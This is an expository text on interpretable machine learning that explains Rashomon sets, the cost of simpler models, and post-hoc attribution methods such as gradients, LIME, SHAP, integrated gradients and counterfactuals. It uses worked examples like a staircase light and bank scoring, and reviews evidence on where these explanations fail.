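Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large because outcomes are noisy. For example, whether someone commits another crime within two years depends partly on events that no record contains, such as finding a job.

To see the effect, suppose that chance reverses each yes-or-no outcome with probability ρ. A model that was wrong on a share e of cases is now wrong on

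e + ρ(1 − 2e)

When ρ is 0.2, a model's 5% error rate rises to 23%, and a second model's 10% error rate rises to 26%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. If the margin θ is three points, the second model was outside the Rashomon set before the noise and is now in it.

Semenova and colleagues focus on a longer chain of events that includes the analyst. First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. If a model is wrong on a share e of cases, the variance of its error on a single case is e(1 − e), which rises from 0.05 to 0.18 when e goes from 5% to 23%. Second, this greater variability makes accuracy on the training data a less reliable guide to accuracy on new cases. With 1,000 cases, the same increase in e raises the standard error of a fixed model's measured error rate from 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points.

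Third, the analyst notices that a complex model does much worse on held-back cases than on training cases, and switches to a simpler class. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, shallower trees did best on held-back cases. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of a simpler class. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 trees that ask one question and 12,960 that ask a first question and then a follow-up on each side. Most of the extra trees are poor. On 19 data sets, the share of good models shrank as the researchers allowed deeper trees or more features.

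They also tested the effect of noise without the analyst, by randomly reversing up to 25% of the outcomes in 12 data sets and counting the good trees of a fixed maximum depth. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. The data sets that were noisy to begin with, including the COMPAS re-arrest records and a set of FICO credit records, also had more good trees than the cleaner ones.

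These experiments support the link between noise and the size of the set, though Semenova and colleagues say the evidence for it comes more from experiments than from tight theoretical bounds. A large set alone does not show that an accurate simple model exists, because each model is compared only with the best one in its own class. If every model in a class is equally bad, they all belong to the Rashomon set and the ratio is 1. The researchers' chain of events avoids this problem because the analyst moves to a simpler class only if held-back accuracy improves.

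### Where the argument fails

Noise doesn't make a good GAM possible for the three-switch light. Suppose a faulty sensor records the wrong state of the light 20% of the time. A network that has learned the rule is then wrong on 20% of the records, while a GAM with pair terms is still wrong on half of them. The noise reduces the gap from 50 percentage points to 30, but no GAM with pair terms comes close to the rule.

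Photographs meet neither condition. Their labels contain little noise that could bring worse models within the margin, and readable models of the pixels are far from the good ones. If every pixel is either black or white, a GAM without pair terms is a linear model, for the same reason as with the switches, and it can't recognise both a photo and its negative. Pair terms would help with some patterns, but the outline of a cat involves many pixels at once.

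The same applies to tasks that depend on combinations of many words, such as writing a program. Researchers who want readable language models therefore change how the network is built. Rudin's group makes its case mainly for tables of data about people, in areas such as criminal justice, health care and lending.

Even there, noise is a reason to look for a simple model but doesn't prove that one exists. Semenova and colleagues call it a "false premise" that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in such fields. The 2019 review of clinical prediction models supports them, but Couronné and colleagues' comparison does not, because random forests had a small average lead over logistic regression. A GAM might have closed part of that gap.

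### The price of a simpler formula

*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) measures how much accuracy is lost on a given dataset by keeping a model simple. It treats a model as a sequence of steps, because people usually explain a formula one piece at a time. For a linear model, each step sets or changes one weight. The analyst finds the lowest error possible with one step, then with two, and so on. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy is lost at each level of simplicity.

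Counting steps is not enough, because the order in which a person hears them also matters. In the researchers' example, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

Height and weight are both on a standard scale and rise with age, but they are so strongly correlated that weight gets a negative sign. The model's average squared error is 0.25, compared with 2.04 for a model with no features. An explanation can start with either feature and reach the same formula in two steps, but the error after the first step is 1.13 if it starts with height and 4.74 if it starts with weight. Starting with weight is worse than using no features because the listener first learns that heavier children are younger.

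Bertsimas and colleagues therefore score an explanation by adding up the errors after every step:

γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … + γᴷcₖ

K is the number of steps, c₁ to cₖ are the errors after each step, so cₖ is the error of the finished model, and the analyst chooses the number γ. Lower scores are better. A large γ favours explanations with few steps, and a small γ favours those whose first steps are accurate. In the example, the most accurate first step has an error of 0.42, but the best second step after it reaches only 0.39 instead of 0.25. A person who wants a good rough answer early has to accept a worse final model or a longer explanation.

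They applied the method to average test scores at Californian schools. The starting model used only the percentage of pupils who qualified for reduced-price lunches.

| Step | Change | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lunch percentage only | 0.122 |
| 1 | Add average income in the district | 0.122 |
| 2 | Reduce the weight on lunches | 0.117 |
| 3 | Add the percentage of English learners | 0.099 |
| 4 | Add spending per pupil | 0.097 |

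The best linear model of any length had an error of 0.095, so four steps closed nearly the whole gap. The first step barely helped until the second step corrected the weight on lunches, which had been acting as a proxy for income.

This loss of accuracy can never be negative, because the researchers measured error on the same data they used to fit the model, and an extra step can always leave the weights unchanged. On new cases, a shorter formula may do better than a longer one, particularly when the data are noisy.

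The school results flatten out like the curves in the 2019 study of Rashomon sets by Semenova and colleagues. On all 52 data sets in that study, the training error of the best model fell at first as the researchers allowed more complexity, then stayed about the same while good models became a smaller share of the class. Analysts can stop adding complexity near the bend, where it no longer improves accuracy much. The school curve covers only linear models, so an analyst would have to fit a GAM or a network to find out whether either does better than 0.095.

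## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

When no interpretable model performs well enough, a bank or hospital may use a deep network and explain each prediction afterwards. The most common kind of explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to a prediction. A linear model provides these numbers directly. Most attribution methods compute them for a network by building a linear approximation of it.

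Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that six existing methods all produced explanations of the same form:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each z is 1 if a feature has its actual value and 0 if the feature is "missing", and each φ is an attribution. The methods differ in what they count as missing and in how they choose the φs. These choices matter even for the staircase light, whose network was

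f = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When both switches are up, at (1, 1), the output is 0. For this output, four well-known methods give each switch attributions of −1, 0, −0.25 and 0.

### The slope at one point

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear image classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, matters a lot to the score. A network has no single weight for each pixel, but close to any one image I₀, a linear model approximates its score S:

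S(I) ≈ w · I + b

Here w is the gradient of S at I₀, the rates at which the score changes with each pixel. For a network of ReLU units, these are the exact weights of the linear function that the network computes in the region containing the image.

To make a saliency map, the user picks a class, and the program computes the slopes for all the pixels in one backward pass through the network. It then takes the absolute value of each slope. A colour photo has three numbers per pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three slopes. This method needs the least computation because one pass is enough for any number of pixels.

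At (1, 1) both hidden units of the staircase network are active, so f = 2 − x₁ − x₂ and the gradient with respect to each switch is −1. If the switches are dimmers, lowering one from 1 to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.1, which matches the gradient.

A gradient can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, although x is the only feature and produced the whole change.

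Saliency maps of photos also tend to look speckled. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average is the exact gradient of a different model, a blurred version of the network, and that the user sets the amount of blur by choosing the amount of noise. If the program drops the gradients' signs before averaging, the result isn't the gradient of any blurred model.

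### A linear fit around one input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a small linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier, and it needs only the classifier's outputs.

To explain the classification of a text, the program makes several thousand copies with random selections of words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It gives a copy at distance D from the original the weight

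π = exp(−D² / σ²)

so that copies close to the original count most. It then selects up to K words and finds the linear model g with the smallest value of

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies z. The slopes of g are the explanation. For a photo, the program divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys some of them out.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-back posts. For one post, the words with large slopes included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

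A LIME user has to choose the components (words or patches), what replaces a missing one, the distance measure, the width σ, the limit K and the number of copies. The copies are random, so a second run can give different slopes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook this uncertainty in the fit.

For the staircase light, let "missing" mean that a switch is down. There are then only four possible copies, the four positions of the switches. Using each of them once, with ordinary straight-line distance, gives these slopes at (1, 1):

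| Width σ | Slope for each switch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.96 |
| 1 | −0.46 |
| 2 | −0.12 |
| All four positions weighted equally | 0 |

When the width σ is narrow, the fit depends almost entirely on (1, 1) and the two positions next to it, where lowering one switch turns the light on, so the slope for each switch is close to −1. When all positions have equal weight, the fit is the best linear model of the light, which always predicts 0.5 and so has slopes of 0. A user can get any slope between −1 and 0 by choosing σ, and nothing in the network determines which width is right.

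The equally weighted fit also gives 0.5 for the position it is meant to explain, where the network gives 0. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well g matches the model on the copies and showing the user the result.

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. In 2016, a laptop took under 3 seconds to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about 10 minutes.

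### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members. If the members join one at a time, each can be given the resulting increase in earnings. That increase depends on who joined earlier, so the rule averages it over every possible order.

Lundberg and Lee's SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) applies the rule to features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the others take their values from a set of background cases, such as the training records. The Shapley value of feature i is

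φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For the light at (1, 1), with the four positions of the switches as background cases, the averages are:

| Switches with their actual values | Average output |
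|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| First only | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

The first switch to join doesn't change the average, because the light is still equally likely to be on or off. The second lowers it by 0.5. Each switch joins second in half the orders, so its Shapley value is −0.25.

The two values add up to −0.5, the difference between the output of 0 and the average output of 0.5. This property is called completeness: the attributions sum to the change in output from a reference. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define it as

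φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − average of f over the background cases

If an attribution method satisfies completeness, its attributions are in the same unit as the model's output. For example, if a model predicts flat prices in thousands, a feature with a Shapley value of 20 accounts for 20,000 of the gap between a flat's predicted price and the average prediction. Gradients and LIME's slopes do not generally satisfy completeness.

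For a linear model with independent features, the formula becomes very simple. When feature i joins, its term in the sum changes from weight × average to weight × value, and nothing else changes. The difference is the same in every order, so

φᵢ = weight × (value − average)

For the 80 m² flat, this gives the same split as before, 20 for size and 15 for age.

Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of the form g(z) that satisfy three conditions. The attributions and the baseline must sum to the model's output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The theorem takes v as given, but v can reasonably be defined in more than one way.

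Suppose a model's output is x₁, and the model ignores a second feature, x₂, that has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Both features average 0 and have the same variance, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. If the method fills in missing features with background values regardless of the known ones, the Shapley values are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. If it uses only background values that are realistic given the known features, then knowing x₂ = 1 raises the expected x₁ to 0.8, assuming a linear relationship. The Shapley values become 0.6 and 0.4, so x₂ gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

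The first definition has a drawback too. It can require the model to price a 30 m² flat with six rooms, a combination probably absent from the training data. Lundberg and Lee used the second to define SHAP but usually approximated it with the first, assuming independent features. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommended the first for almost all uses, while Aas and colleagues recommended the second for risk management. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a feature needs the first, since the second also measures what the feature's value implies about other features.

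### How programs approximate Shapley values

The number of sets S doubles with each added feature. With 20 features there are about a million sets, and each one requires the model's output on every background case. Sarpong and Commey say exact calculation is generally infeasible beyond 20 features, so programs use shortcuts.

The simplest is to sample random orders. The variance of the estimate falls in proportion to the number of orders, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times the computing. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, samples sets of features and runs a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. For a set of k features out of n, the weight is

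(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With ten features, a set of one has a weight of 0.1 and a set of five about 0.0014. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the fit to match the model exactly at both and so guarantees completeness. A regression over all the sets gives the exact Shapley values. For the light, it has to pass through 0.5 when neither switch is known and 0 when both are, which gives −0.25 per switch.

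Explanation methods designed for one kind of model can do better than general ones. TreeSHAP calculates exact Shapley values for tree ensembles in time proportional to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. Deep networks have no equally general shortcut. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values for a whole network by combining the values for its small parts. Sarpong and Commey call it an empirical heuristic for all but simple architectures.

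### Adding up slopes along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that used gradients but didn't fail where the output is flat. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes on the way from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point in the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the feature moves. In the example of 1 − relu(1 − x), the slope is 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and 0 between x = 1 and x = 2. The average slope is therefore ½, and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in output.

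Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), because adding up the small changes in f along the path from the baseline x′ to the input x gives the total change. In a linear model the slope is constant, so each feature's attribution is weight × (value − baseline).

For the light, the baseline is (0, 0), and both dimmers rise together to (1, 1). The slope for each is +1 until they reach one half and −1 after that, so each raises the output by a half and then lowers it by a half. The average slope is therefore 0, and each switch gets an attribution of 0.

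In practice, the program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct one, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′). If they don't, the sum needs more steps. Sampled Shapley values can take much more computation. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels one at a time in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

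The most important choice is the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an input that contains no signal and gets a score near zero, such as a black image. But the formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly 0, even if the network recognised a black cat by its colour. For text, they set the word embeddings to zero, which doesn't correspond to any actual text.

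The path is also a choice. If the first dimmer goes all the way up before the second one moves, the first gets +1 and the second gets −1. The attributions also add up to 0, as they do for any path. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features equally. Shapley values with one baseline also treat them equally, because they average over all the paths that move one feature at a time.

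Integrated gradients and Shapley values often agree, but not always. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients attribute the whole change of 1 to x₁. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can change. In each order, f changes only when the second feature does, so each feature gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

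Other methods pass a quantity backwards through the network, layer by layer, and divide it among the units by fixed rules. The best known are DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). DeepLIFT needs only one forward and one backward pass, but Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and each method gives the two networks different attributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that avoid this problem.

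### Why the answers for the light differ

| Method | On a linear model | On the light at (1, 1) | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | weight | −1 | How fast does the output change if one dimmer moves slightly? |
| LIME, equal weights | roughly proportional to the weight | 0 | Over all four positions, does the output tend to rise or fall with this switch? |
| SHAP, four positions as background | weight × (value − average) | −0.25 | What is this switch's share of the gap between the output and the average output? |
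| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | weight × (value − baseline) | 0 | What is this switch's share of the change since both were down? |

On a linear model, each entry is the weight or a simple multiple of it, so a reader can convert one method's answer into another's. The entry for LIME comes from a result that Wilming and colleagues cite. The answers for the light can't be converted this way, because the effect of each switch depends on the position of the other.

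Each number is nevertheless correct. Near (1, 1), moving a dimmer changes the output at a rate of −1. Over the four positions, the light is on half the time whether a given switch is up or down, so the trend is 0. With both up, the output is 0.5 below average, and the switches have identical effects, so each accounts for half the gap. The output is the same with both down as with both up, so there is no change to attribute to either switch.

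The difference between SHAP and integrated gradients here comes entirely from the reference. With (1, 0) as the baseline, only the second switch changes, so integrated gradients assign 0 to the first switch and −1 to the second. With (0, 1), they assign −1 and 0, and with (1, 1), they assign 0 to both. Averaged over all four baselines, each switch gets −0.25, the same as with SHAP. Sarpong and Commey reach the same conclusion using the product of two features, and they ask researchers to report the reference and other assumptions with every attribution.

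A reader with all four rows of numbers still couldn't tell that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. That rule is an interaction, which one number per feature can't represent. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions that also give a number to each pair of features. One of them, the Shapley–Taylor index, gives each switch +1 and the pair −2 when the baseline is (0, 0). These numbers express the rule, since either switch alone turns the light on and the pair's −2 cancels the two +1s when both are up. But these extensions have the same limits as a GAM with pair terms.

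### The nearest input with a different outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to another result, for example "the bank would have approved the loan if the flat had been 10 m² larger". Wilming and colleagues give the usual formulation, from Wachter and colleagues (2017). For an input x and a desired output y*, the program searches for the input x* that minimises

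λ × (f(x*) − y*)² + distance(x*, x)

The first term penalises distance from the desired output y*, and the second penalises large changes to the input. A larger λ brings the output closer to y*. For a linear model, the solution is the nearest point on the decision boundary, which a short calculation gives exactly.

The user has to choose how to measure distance, and this choice can change the advice. Suppose the staircase light counts as on when the network's output is at least 0.5. Starting from (1, 1), the nearest setting by straight-line distance that turns the light on lowers both dimmers to 0.75. If distance is instead the total amount of turning, lowering just one dimmer to 0.5 is equally near. With ordinary switches, there are two equally near counterfactuals, one for each switch. A bank would also have to rule out changes that an applicant can't make, such as becoming younger.

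The nearest counterfactual can be very hard to find for a network, so programs usually follow the gradient to a nearby one, though a nearer one may exist.

A counterfactual describes the model and may mislead a reader about the world. In Wilming and colleagues' two-feature example, the nearest counterfactual changes both the informative feature and the suppressor variable, although the suppressor has no relation to the target.

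### A readable copy of the whole network

The methods so far explain one prediction at a time. A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a small decision tree, trained to imitate the network on all inputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) describes the approach. An analyst runs the network on a set of inputs and fits the readable model to the network's outputs instead of the real outcomes. This takes one run of the network per input and one round of ordinary training. The analyst can then read the surrogate like any other tree or formula, with no further computation.

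Fidelity is the closeness of the copy to the network. For yes-or-no outputs, it can be the share of inputs on which the two agree. For quantities, a common score is

1 − (average squared difference between surrogate and network) / (variance of the network's outputs)

A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always gives the network's average output scores 0. The best linear surrogate for the light scores 0 on the four positions, since it always gives 0.5. A decision tree that splits on the first switch and then on the second scores 1.

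The score depends on which inputs the analyst tests. Suppose the switches are dimmers and all settings are equally likely. A tree that splits each dimmer's range at one half then scores only 0.5, even with the best possible output for each of its four branches. An analyst who tested only the four extreme positions would report a perfect copy.

Fidelity also compares only outputs, so a high score would not have answered Rudin's objection to ProPublica's stand-in for COMPAS.

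## Do post-hoc explanations recover what was lost?

The sign of a weight in a linear model shows whether raising a feature will raise the output. People often read attributions for a network in the same way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a team that used Shapley values to study a clinical trial's eligibility rules and concluded that a rule with a value close to zero had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. Such a conclusion can be wrong. In the staircase light example, integrated gradients give each switch an attribution of 0 when both are up, yet flipping either one turns the light on.

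### Predicting the effect of a change

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem extends well beyond a few unusual cases. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linearity means that when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, the method gives each feature the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

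Suppose two banks score applicants by income alone, in thousands, with straight lines between the points in this table.

| Income | Score at bank A | Score at bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 45 | 45 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 55 | 55 | 45 |
| 80 | 30 | 30 |

An applicant earns 50, and the reference cases are two people who earn 20 and 80. The reference cases' average score is 30 at both banks, so completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus that average, 50 − 30 = 20, at both. Integrated gradients from a baseline income of 20 also give 20. But a small pay rise would raise the applicant's score at bank A and lower it at bank B, so the attribution can't show which way the score would move.

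The proof generalises this trick to any behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling, and any attribution value. Bending the function further away, where some of the reference cases lie, can make the average produce the chosen value. Linearity extends the argument to tables with many columns, because income must get the same attribution as before if the model ignores the other columns. ReLU networks can represent functions bent in this way, so any attribution value can come from a network whose output rises near the input or from one whose output falls there.

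To state the result precisely, suppose a user must decide from the attribution alone whether the output rises or falls. Let the specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right about any rising model, and the sensitivity the lowest chance of being right about any falling one. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attribution and answers "falling" 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, which reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

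This is a worst-case result, and explanations of a bank's own network may be much more reliable than explanations of the worst network in its class. So Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image collections. For 20 test cases per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output tended to rise or fall, and whether it varied much. Predictions from SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images. The table results are stronger evidence than the image results, because the image test was harsh. It treated single pixels as features, but people usually read a saliency map by region.

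The researchers' remedy is to state the question and then put it to the model directly. An applicant who wants to know whether earning 51 would help needs one more run of the bank's network. Broader questions take more runs. Suppose the output can't change faster than L per unit of a feature, and an auditor wants to know whether it ever moves by more than ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Trying n random values detects a relevant change with a probability of at least

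1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never raises a false alarm. If 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, then 22 runs are enough for a 90% chance. For ten features at once, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues give an example that takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. Direct queries can thus recover particular answers that a linear model's owner would get from the weights, but each new applicant needs new runs.

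### Maps that barely depend on the model

A more basic requirement is that an explanation should change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, working back from the output towards the input, and compared each saliency map with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

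Maps made from plain gradients changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from GradCAM, which marks regions of a photo using the last convolutional layer. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps even when every weight was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without a trained model.

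The signs of integrated gradients' attributions stopped correlating with the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of the bird in the test photo stayed visible in the attribution map, because the method multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline. Someone who looked only at the map could have mistaken it for an explanation of a working network.

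*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed how much these tests prove, showing that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified test in which images contained several objects and only one determined the label. If a photo contains only one bird, perhaps almost any method will mark the bird, whatever the weights. The problem persists in newer methods, however. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image network and found that the maps from SplitLRP had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

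Deletion tests are a stricter check on explanations. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked the inputs to a forecasting model in order of their attributions, highest first. Across 30 series, this changed the forecasts much faster than masking them in random order did. Starting from a blank input and revealing the inputs with the highest attributions first also restored the original forecasts faster than random order. The attributions therefore contained information about the model. But beating random order is easy, and masking an input is a large change, so the test doesn't show how a forecast would respond to a small one.

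### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used post-hoc explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

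Nearly all the interviewees thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable. They looked instead at whether the top features, their order and their signs matched. Krishna and colleagues turned these checks into scores. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists that share three features score 0.6. The researchers compared six methods on four data sets and found that they often disagreed. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlations were below 0.5.

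Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey argue that most disagreements of this kind are unsurprising, because the methods compute different quantities, as they did for the staircase light. Before calling two methods inconsistent, they recommend checking that both explain the same output, use the same reference and treat missing features alike, and then measuring the approximation error in each. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement.

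This defends the methods, but it is less useful to the people who rely on them. A loan officer who sees two lists of reasons would have to know what each method computes before deciding which list answers the applicant's question.

### Different explanations for equally accurate models

Explanations can also differ when the analyst keeps the method fixed and changes the model. Take the bank that approved a loan when

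4 × (steady job) + 3 × (no missed payments) + 1 × (existing customer) − 5 ≥ 0

A second bank could use weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a constant of −3. Both formulas approve the same applicants, those with a steady job and at least one of the other two features. Yet at the first bank a clean payment record counts three times as much as being an existing customer, while at the second they count equally. Two explanations could therefore contradict each other even if each were perfectly faithful to the score it explained.

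Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, looked for such conflicts on 24 data sets. In 93,510 comparisons between models that made the same predictions, SHAP's rankings of the features had a correlation below 0.5 in 35.4% of cases. The rankings usually agreed much more closely between two tree-based models than between a tree-based model and a linear one. Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove this gap if the features interact, because a linear model can't represent interactions. But the study counted predictions as the same if the yes-or-no decisions matched, so the models could be computing quite different scores, like the two banks.

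In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) reported more reassuring results from five public data sets. SHAP explanations from different accurate models varied widely when the models were trained on fewer than 128 cases, but converged as the number grew. The two findings are compatible because Poiret and colleagues averaged the attributions over many cases, and one of their two measures gave little weight to unimportant features, whereas a rank correlation counts a swap between two minor features as much as a swap between two major ones.

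Correlated features make rankings less stable, just as they make a linear model's weights less stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear. It proposes training several models and dividing the average gap between two features' attributions by the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the features' order reverses from the average in about 16% of models when the ratio is 1, and in about 2% when it is 2.

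A refused applicant needs an explanation of the model the bank used, so other models with different explanations are irrelevant to the applicant. They matter much more to a scientist who hopes to learn from one model which features are related to a disease. Hidden layers don't cause this difficulty, since the two banks' formulas are both linear.

### Credit for suppressor variables

A scientist with this aim also has to watch for suppressor variables, features that improve predictions only by cancelling noise in others. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a model that predicts a disease unrelated to age but uses age to correct a blood-pressure reading. They propose that an attribution method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the target. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance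 propagation and counterfactual explanations all fail this condition.

Deletion tests can't detect the failure. Removing age makes the predictions worse, so a method that credits age will appear faithful. In a sense it is, because the model does use age, and an engineer deciding which columns to keep would miss that if age's attribution were zero. Haufe and colleagues recognise that engineers and doctors need different information, and conclude that no current method can serve every purpose.

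They make the same criticism of linear models and GAMs, which is why they consider the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability misleading. Their point about the data is sound, since no model, however simple, shows by itself why a feature helps. But a linear model shows exactly how it corrects for age, whereas a positive or negative attribution from a network doesn't show whether the network makes such a correction.

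In the linear example with two instruments, the activation pattern assigned no importance to the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended this idea to networks with a method called PatternLocal. The method first fits a linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then uses real training cases, with more weight on those near the input, to calculate how each feature varies with the linear model's output.

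Their example combines a suppressor with an interaction. Let s₁, s₂ and d be independent, and let the features be x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The target is positive when s₁ and s₂ have the same sign, so the ideal score is (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). At the point (2, 1, 0), its slopes are 1, 2 and 1. The suppressor x₃ thus gets as much credit as x₁. If d has a variance of 1, x₃ has covariances of 1, −1 and 1 with the three features, and its covariance with the linear model's output is

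1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = 0

PatternLocal therefore gives x₃ no credit. This calculation uses covariances from the whole data set. If the method used only cases extremely close to the input, the weighting would weaken the correlations between features, and the suppressor would regain much of its credit.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images where they knew which pixels carried information about the target. They hid simple block shapes in noise, and in some images they smoothed the noise so that background pixels became suppressors. PatternLocal did much better overall than the other attribution methods when the answer depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes were moved and rotated. But with rotated shapes and smoothed noise, edge detectors matched or beat it. The shapes' sharp outlines gave the edge detectors an advantage there, but the edge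 detectors failed on example brain scans with artificial lesions.

These results probably overstate how well PatternLocal would do in a hospital. Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings by comparing its maps with the correct answers, which nobody has for real scans. PatternLocal also needs roughly aligned images and representative training data near each input. The researchers advise treating saliency maps as suggestive.

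### Do explanations help people?

An imperfect explanation could still be useful if it helped people predict a model's behavior, catch its errors or make better decisions. Haufe and colleagues cite a growing number of studies that found no measurable relation between giving people explanations and how well they and the AI performed together. In one of them, by Bansal and colleagues, people tended to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

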